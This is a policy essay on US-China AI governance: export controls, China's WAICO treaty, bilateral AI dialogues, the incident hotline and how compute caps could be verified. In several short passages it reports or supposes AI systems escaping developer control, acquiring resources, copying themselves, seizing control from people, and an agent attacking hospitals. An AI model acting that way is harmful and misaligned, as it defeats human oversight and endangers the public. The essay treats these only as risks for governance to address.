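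Bessent argues that American labs must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead does help with cybersecurity, because a country with better models can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers exploit them. It protects much less against accidents, because a system that escapes its developers' control could harm the United States whichever country built it, and a lead makes it more likely that the developers are American. It also gives China a reason to speed up, if Chinese officials regard an American lead as Bessent regards a Chinese one.

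### Chip licences

A company that wants to send an advanced AI chip to China must apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence. The department consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, and may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules set technical thresholds, so a weaker chip may need no licence. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. This matters because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has them made in Taiwan.

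The Biden administration introduced the main controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market. When Washington tightened the thresholds a year later, the company designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

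China still could not buy Nvidia's newest chips. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own "chip stack", and he thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the policy, so his estimate is weak evidence of how far behind Chinese chipmakers are. The low number of orders is more informative, because it suggests that China is willing to give up some computing power now to depend less on the United States later.

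A company in China can also use a chip without importing it by renting time on a server in Malaysia, so that only data crosses the border. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to restrict this practice. As Business Standard describes the rule, data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence for the export of advanced chips to customers in those countries. Washington could then refuse chips to a data centre it expects to serve Chinese clients.

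Experts told the Associated Press that this had closed a significant loophole, which gave Chinese users access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. Bessent said only that remote access "has been curtailed", which seems the safer description because the rule names five countries and chips already installed there will keep working.

Politics partly explains the timing. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had helped shape the White House's China policy, over an alleged espionage case. Bessent had also said that his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's disagreed over chip restrictions, though he now played down the differences and said that everyone was following the president's instructions.

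### Leverage or mistrust?

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls give the United States something to trade. The best evidence is the one-year deal that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, reached in the autumn of 2025, which The Express Tribune describes as a partial rollback of trade and technology controls. China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

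The United States and China exchanged relief from each other's trade measures, and neither accepted limits on its AI in return. The administration would also find it difficult to trade its most important chip controls for such limits. It can't offer China the best chips as a reward for signing a treaty if it believes that national security depends on denying them, and a willingness to offer them may lead Chinese officials to doubt that the controls were ever about security. The controls also provide less leverage as China learns to do without American chips, which the weak demand for the H200 suggests it is trying to do.

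The damage to trust is easier to see, though nobody has measured it. China's complaint to the Security Council in 2023 was an early sign. Kurtenbach and Castillo (2026), in *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, call the chip limits "a constant source of strain". But rivals who distrust each other do sign treaties, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed several while restricting trade with each other. The frequent changes of policy may do more harm than the controls themselves. After the reversals over the H20, a Chinese negotiator might reasonably doubt that a promise of chips would last.

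The earlier model of a secret head start suggests that the controls make China's promise to hold back more believable but the American promise less so. With fewer chips, China could gain less by cheating, while the United States could gain more because China would struggle to catch up. An agreement needs both promises to be believable. The controls would help a treaty most if the United States offered to relax them in stages as each side showed that it was complying, but the administration's stated policy includes no such offer.

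### How good is the American case?

The strongest argument for the American position is that compliance with a treaty would be harder to verify in China than in the United States. American companies would face courts, journalists and employees who might report a breach, so the United States would probably comply. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether a secret Chinese project had stopped, and the United States might never regain a lead it gave up in the meantime. Export controls, by contrast, slow China now and do not require its agreement. Washington can still negotiate later if the danger proves greater than it looks, and it will not have delayed useful technology unnecessarily if the danger proves small.

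The case against waiting is that the United States can ask for the most while its chips are the best and China still wants them. If it waits until Chinese developers have caught up, it will have to negotiate as an equal, or perhaps after a disaster. Waiting also does nothing about the danger from American laboratories. The administration opposes strict rules at home and has largely left that danger to the companies. Most of its stated objections would not apply to a treaty with China that allowed unequal amounts of compute, set up no international regulator and offered chips in exchange for compliance.

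Verification would remain an obstacle even to that treaty. If inspectors could catch a breach quickly without learning either side's secrets, the American refusal would be hard to defend to anyone who takes the danger seriously. Without such inspections, the United States could reasonably refuse a cap on frontier training, but not a duty to report accidents.

### Congress and the public

Much of the opposition to Trump's policy in Congress comes from members who think he is too soft on China. In autumn 2025 Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, accused him of giving in on export controls of critical technology (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump Folding To China*). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to bring remote access to chips under the export laws. The same month its foreign affairs committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would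 let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Business Standard reports that the Nvidia affair has encouraged members who want stricter controls.

Others want stricter rules for American companies. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a government testing programme before release. Such a law would address the criticism that Washington could regulate at home but doesn't. It would also give American negotiators a domestic standard to propose abroad, which Leicht says they lack.

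The American public is more cautious about AI than the administration is. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention China or a treaty, and people might answer differently if they thought a rival would ignore the rules.

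In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed registered voters on AI proposals, with arguments for and against each, before asking for their views. More than seven in ten, including most Republicans, favoured working to create an international agency to oversee large AI projects, and a similar share supported a treaty against weapons that fire on people without human control. Few voters will read such a briefing, and a real treaty would face a campaign against it. Still, the results make it hard to argue that public opinion forces the administration to reject international rules.

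Public support would not be enough to bring the United States into a treaty. The president decides whether to negotiate. The National's *Trump begins China visit marked by high-stakes talks on war and trade* (2026) describes the midterm elections just before Trump's Asian trip as a defeat for his party. A more hostile Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, which he can veto, but it can't make him open talks. If a later president signed a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret explosions.

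A president can avoid a Senate vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement instead, which still binds the country under international law. But a later president can usually withdraw from it without Congress's approval. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

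## Does China want binding global rules?

The Chinese government supports much of what the Trump administration rejects, at least in principle. It wants the UN to lead on AI governance, and in 2026 it set up an international organisation for AI by treaty. But it does not appear to have proposed a binding limit on frontier models, and it has said little about how much outside inspection it would accept.

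### What Beijing says

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China called for AI to always remain under human control and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern it. China also objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, a complaint that fits American chip controls.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Most of its 13 points are about developing and spreading AI, for example by building data centres, supporting open-source software and training people in poorer countries. On safety, the government proposes risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats and joint emergency responses. A treaty could turn this information sharing into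 a duty to report accidents, but the plan itself is only a declaration, with no cap on compute and no penalty for ignoring it.

In 2026 Xi again called for AI to stay under human control. Almost any government could agree to that, because it could mean anything from requiring an off switch to banning superintelligence.

China's rules for its own companies are better evidence, because they place a burden on those companies. Since 2023, developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and complete a security assessment. Much of this is about political content, but the process gives regulators practice in examining models. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).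 But the State Council, China's cabinet, had planned to send the legislature a draft AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, and did so in neither year.

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

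In 2024 a Chinese national standards committee had already listed, among the risks of AI, that systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The Qiushi essay brought this idea to a new audience. Party officials read Qiushi to learn how the leadership thinks, so a warning there is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than one in a speech to foreigners. But the essay is not policy, and the government also wants AI used throughout the economy. In 2025 it set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

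If China's leaders share the essay's view of the danger, they may see the AI race as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But American officials would have to believe that China's leaders hold this view, and one essay is unlikely to convince them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference as the Action Plan. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

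In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. Two weeks later eight more countries signed: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, and the United States is not known to be one of them.

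Chinese reports treat a country as a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation once it has signed its agreement, though a signature alone does not bind the country. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). He still described the organisation as in preparation, so the agreement was probably not yet in force. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

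The most detailed account of the agreement is *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, by the Xinhua reporters Sun and Zhou (2026). They write that the agreement sets out the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, but they don't describe the organisation's organs or voting rules, or say who will pay for it. These details will matter because an organisation in which every member has a veto could hardly impose anything on China, and one that depends on Chinese money might not try to.

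They also list three areas of work. The priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Second, the organisation will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source development. Third, it will support the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 text on digital technology. The list omits the guidelines that Ma promised, although *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, includes harmonising technical standards among the new organisation's main functions.

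None of this obliges a member to restrain AI. Sun and Zhou report that joining will not place "unnecessary" limits on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with non-members. That wording allows limits that members think necessary, and the stated aims include making AI safe. But the accounts of the agreement mention no cap on compute, no duty to report accidents and no inspections.

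WAICO is therefore a legally binding agreement about AI, and governments concluded it within a year of China's proposal. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, presents the quick ratification as China's answer to governance that is fragmented and lags behind the technology. The speed shows that great-power rivalry cannot stop every AI treaty. It is much weaker evidence that countries would agree to limits on frontier models, since they join readily when a treaty requires little of them.

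### Would China let inspectors in?

Chatham House's claim that China "cannot accept" outside access to model weights and training is better described as an inference. The Chinese government does not seem to have said publicly whether it would let outsiders examine AI models under a treaty. Its 2023 initiative favours AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but leaves open who would do the reviewing.

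China's record in arms control gives the inference some support. During the nuclear test ban treaty talks in the 1990s, China wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start, and the final text requires at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve each one. In 2008 and again in 2014, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space. Neither draft included a verification system, which was part of the reason the United States objected to both. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

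But China has accepted foreign inspectors in other sensitive industries. The IAEA inspects some of its civilian nuclear facilities, working with government-controlled Chinese agencies. International inspectors also visit Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These precedents are limited, because China keeps its nuclear weapons outside IAEA inspection and no member of the chemical convention has ever used its right to demand an inspection at short notice. Still, they show that Beijing has no general rule against foreigners checking what happens on its territory.

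Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese experts joined Western researchers in Venice in 2024 to call for methods for states to check each other's claims about AI safety. A similar meeting in Shanghai in 2025 called for verifiable red lines for AI. Some of these experts advise officials, but their signatures don't commit the government.

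The secrecy of model weights is also an odd obstacle to attribute to China in particular, since many of its best-known developers publish their weights while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. An inspector could download the published weights without visiting a laboratory. However, those weights reveal little about how a developer trained a model, or about military models and models still in development, which would worry a treaty partner most.

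Beijing would also have to make its provinces comply. Local officials gain from successful companies and have sometimes protected them from national rules. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in northern China under-reported emissions, and enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province might protect a favored AI company in the same way. China could then violate a treaty without the central government intending it, and foreign inspectors might find it hard to tell whether the violation was deliberate.

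The evidence supports a narrower claim than Chatham House's, which is that China would probably resist giving a rival's inspectors free access to unreleased models. It might accept checks that Chinese officials help to carry out, or that reveal less, but nobody can know until someone makes a specific offer.

### How far behind is China?

China's interest in a treaty depends partly on how far its AI developers are behind their American rivals. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, based on benchmark scores. The gap may be larger for some abilities. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind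 on cyber*, 2026).

Both figures only approximate the gap between the two countries. The best Chinese model could be closer than Kimi, since some Chinese developers also keep their weights secret, and American companies may have better models that they have not released. China is further behind in chips. It also seems to spend less, though the comparison is rough. Chatham House reports that Chinese investment in AI was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, while American private investment alone was $110 billion.

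If the American lead is three months rather than a year, the United States gives up less by accepting a common limit at the level of the best American model, and the two governments have less to argue about when they set it. But China also has less to gain by signing.

The risk from cheating changes in the opposite direction. Suppose both countries accept that limit, each can make a month's progress in a month, and a secret project takes six months to discover. The table shows which country would be ahead when the project was discovered.

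| | American lead of 12 months at signing | American lead of 3 months at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States cheats | United States ahead by 12 months | United States ahead by 6 months |
| Only China cheats | United States ahead by 6 months | China ahead by 3 months |

If the United States led China by a year, it could tolerate slow inspections there, because a Chinese project that broke the treaty would still be behind when inspectors found it. A three-month lead would be too short for that. A narrow gap therefore makes fast verification more important to Washington, although it also makes the terms of a treaty easier to settle. Fast verification matters to China in either case, because American cheating would leave it further behind.

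The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress as quickly without newer American models to learn from. American companies have accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. If much of China's progress depends on this, a halt in the United States would also slow a secret Chinese project, and a China that cheated would end up further back than the table shows.

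Which country a treaty would hurt more also depends on what it limits. A cap on each country's total compute would hurt the United States more, because it has more chips. China would lose more from a ban on publishing the weights of very capable models, since its companies use open weights to win users abroad and supporting open-source AI is part of WAICO's work. Such a ban is an obvious candidate for a safety treaty because no government can recall weights once people have downloaded them. China's support for limits would be more convincing if it included support for this ban.

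### Supporter, follower or rival?

Analysts can read China's proposals in at least three ways. One is that Beijing sincerely wants limits. The Communist Party has strong reasons to fear a technology it can't control, and it regulated chatbots while Chinese companies were still trying to catch up with OpenAI. The Qiushi essay fits this reading, but the WAICO agreement fits it badly. China was free to propose even a small duty of restraint, and instead it reassured members that they would face no unnecessary limits.

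China's official plans concentrate on access to technology and on removing barriers to it, which suggests that China would rather catch up with better chips than stop the United States by treaty. As the follower, it would certainly gain time from a common limit. But if it mainly wanted rules that slow the United States, it would naturally propose a cap on frontier training, since it would lose nothing if the United States publicly refused. It may also worry that a cap agreed now would bind its own developers later.

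The third reading is that China is building a bloc. Chatham House sees it strengthening a parallel system of international institutions as the United States withdraws from existing ones. In June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper on making global governance "more just and equitable" and stepped up preparations for WAICO, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai, and common technical standards could help Chinese companies sell to its members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the world's developing countries.

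Calling it a bloc goes too far for now. The agreement leaves members free to work with anyone, and Brazil and Indonesia have close ties to the West as well as to China. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The United States is also asking countries to join its own technology partnership, Pax Silica. If either China or the United States makes countries choose between them, "bloc" will be a more accurate description.

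The three motives can coexist, and different officials may hold different ones. On the public evidence, China's wish for influence and access explains WAICO better than a wish to limit AI does. The Qiushi warning may still be sincere, because a government can fear superintelligence and yet decline to propose limits it expects Washington to refuse.

China's response to a specific American offer would reveal more about its motives than further speeches. If the United States proposed a common limit with inspections in both countries, a China that mainly wanted to slow its rival would accept the limit but argue for weak inspections, while one that feared the technology itself would also want strong inspections, at least in America. China's behaviour after catching up would reveal even more, because any interest in a common limit that came from being behind would disappear once it took the lead.

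Other evidence could arrive sooner. If the promised AI law requires developers to seek permission before training the most capable models, or to report dangerous failures, China will have adopted at home the kind of rule a treaty would contain. WAICO's first budget and voting rules will show how far China controls it. Its first standards will show whether members intend to do anything about dangerous models or mainly to make their systems compatible with Chinese ones.

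## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI. In 2024 they held one round of talks and agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. In 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and promised to build a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions.

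### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and American officials had pressed China to match it. Neither leader probably gave up much, since there is no sign that either wanted a computer to launch missiles. The commitment doesn't cover AI that advises the person who decides, so it would still be met if a president had ten minutes to respond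 to a false warning from an AI system.

Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. Doing so would have meant revealing how it commands its nuclear forces, which no nuclear power does willingly.

### Two versions of one text

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, says the meeting brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, found few major new deals in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) and expects later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

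The two governments took more specific steps in September, when they discussed AI at a round of trade negotiations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and focused on creating a channel for incidents. Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt work on safety.

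On 24 September, the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for safeguards at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had published what they had agreed.

The White House said the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentences. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two versions side by side. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI" and gives the date of the next exchange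 as "in" November rather than "by" November. The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording together.

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice of words. The difference does little harm in a press statement, but under a treaty, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent in the usual sense.

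Both texts leave out most of what an official would need to know before using the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

China's foreign ministry announced a separate plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). That could help if a military AI system caused a confrontation, but the one-page Chinese statement contained few details.

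### Did the dialogue meet in November?

After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November session might settle. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. The two countries would first need to agree on what makes a risk serious or a model out of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the channel cannot rest on verbal promises.

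This is the most demanding version of the channel to appear in Chinese state media, and it comes close to a binding duty to report accidents. But an article on social media doesn't commit the Chinese government. According to Beijing Daily, a reporter asked a foreign ministry spokeswoman on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the responsible department.

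Bessent described a more modest agenda on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are a sensible place to start because, if American and Chinese laboratories measured dangerous abilities in the same way, a later agreement could refer to the results. But Bessent did not commit to slowing development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

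Neither government appears to have announced that a separate November session took place, or who attended. In the Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the dialogue should take up next, and the photo caption described the session as due that month. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have counted as the exchange, which is how the Korea Times had interpreted the White House's deadline. If so, AI was one of several topics that afternoon, along with Taiwan, drugs, farm goods and telephone fraud.

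There is no public evidence that the incident channel is working either. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Governments may have good reasons to keep some details private, such as the names of operators, but they have less reason to hide whether the channel exists.

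### Humans in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

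These versions would permit different things. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, and each drone then chooses its own targets. The attack satisfies the third version, because a human launched it, but violates the first, because the drones make military decisions with no human involved. It might or might not satisfy the second.

The word "major" may leave out a single drone strike, an intrusion into a power company's network or the jamming of a satellite, any of which could start a larger fight. Some exception is probably necessary, since ships' missile defences can already fire faster than a person could approve each shot. But Bessent did not say which actions count as major or what "involved" requires. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour is involved, although he may have no time to examine any of them. Negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous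 weapons have the same difficulty.

China does not appear to have confirmed the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, because Xi's general phrase could cover military decisions and Chinese readouts often omit points that the other side considers important. But neither government has published a text of the understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how it would work.

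The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is the stronger of the two. Both governments published it, and it requires human control over the decision to use those weapons, while Bessent's versions refer only to human involvement.

| Item | Published wording | Who has confirmed it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text | Both governments | A conversation |
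| Human control of nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | Matching statements | Both governments | A declaration |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nearly identical statements | Both governments | A declaration, with a promise to meet again |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Nearly identical statements | Both governments | A promise to build a channel, with no stated duty to use it |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | None | United States only | A reported oral understanding |

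The United States and China published separate statements in September, and neither government has described them as legally binding. None of the five items comes with verification or a penalty. Informal documents can sometimes bind states, as in 1994, when the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers created obligations for Qatar and Bahrain. But those ministers had signed a single text that recorded specific commitments.

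### What can a hotline do without trust?

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, which operators tested with messages every hour. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct line. An annex specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment each side would supply. The public texts on the AI channel contain no comparable technical detail.

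The hotline was useful even though the two governments distrusted each other. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, and the United States sent warplanes towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet forces in the area could check his message against what the planes did.

An AI incident may be much harder to observe, so a message about one is more useful if it contains something the other side can check. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese servers attacks American hospitals, and Washington sees a 30% chance that Beijing ordered the attack. A message calling it an accident wouldn't change that estimate if a guilty government would be just as likely to send it. But suppose Beijing could also send technical details that would help stop the agent, and Washington thinks an innocent government would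 send them 80% of the time and a guilty one 10%. If the details arrive, the chance that Beijing ordered the attack falls to about 5%. If they don't, it rises to about 66%. When a working channel exists, silence is also evidence, so an innocent government has a reason to use the channel quickly.

A communication channel doesn't guarantee that either side will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

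A hotline can't make a government report its own failures. A country that admits losing control of a model reveals what the model can do and gives its rival an argument for new sanctions. The government may not even know about the failure if the developer has hidden it. The Soviet Union had a working hotline in 1986, yet it did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident until Sweden had detected the radiation.

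Nor would a channel reveal a secret project to build a more powerful model. It carries only what the sender chooses to disclose.

### First steps or substitutes?

The Cold War offers some support for the view that a communication channel can lead to binding terms. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 that they could use when they chose. A 1971 agreement required them to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline for urgent messages. The hotline may not have caused the agreement, since fear of nuclear war could explain both, but because of it, the officials who wrote the agreement already had a way to send the warnings.

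Something similar could happen with AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, according to Xinhua. Abiri wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring it closer to regulation.

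The other reading is that the talks let both governments look responsible while they continue to race. Trump said before the Washington summit that he expected no guardrails to come out of it. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, he spoke against regulation and his administration tightened chip controls. China also gains, because it can show other countries that Washington treats it as an equal on AI, and it does not have to open its laboratories or accept limits. Pressure for a treaty could weaken if people worried about AI see a dialogue and a hotline and conclude that governments are dealing with the problem.

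An earlier understanding between the two countries, on hacking, is a useful warning. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a dialogue and a hotline on cybercrime. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It may have restrained China for a time, but no treaty on hacking followed.

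Which reading is more plausible depends on the kind of agreement. A duty to report incidents would need a staffed line and a shared definition of an incident, so work on the channel would make it easier to adopt. Nothing agreed so far, except perhaps common testing methods, would similarly make it easier to adopt a cap on frontier training. Wilkinson and colleagues had allowed for limited cooperation in narrow areas, so the 2026 talks do not refute their argument about frontier AI. But the rivals did agree on a practical measure within six months of the argument's publication, without a disaster to force them.

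Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects the main unfinished business to be tariff cuts and the trade truce. If they discuss AI, agreeing on a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one would be more useful than another general statement about human control, because each government could then tell whether the other had kept its word.

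## Could anyone check that states were keeping an AI agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a single AI model. Inspectors would have to find out where each country's AI chips are, what they are running, and whether the government has failed to declare any sites. They could already do much of this at large, declared data centres if governments let them in. They have no reliable way to find small, undeclared ones, and how much that matters depends partly on how high the cap is.

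### Chips, power and time

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. They compare chips to the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can do as much arithmetic per second as 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer uses low-precision arithmetic and gets half a chip's theoretical speed. An H100 then does about 10^15 operations per second, so 10^24 operations would take one chip about 11,700 days, or 1,000 chips about 12 days. An H100 uses 700 watts, but servers and cooling raise a data centre's needs to roughly a kilowatt per chip, so 1,000 chips need about one megawatt (MW). The table extends the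 calculation to other sites and caps.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

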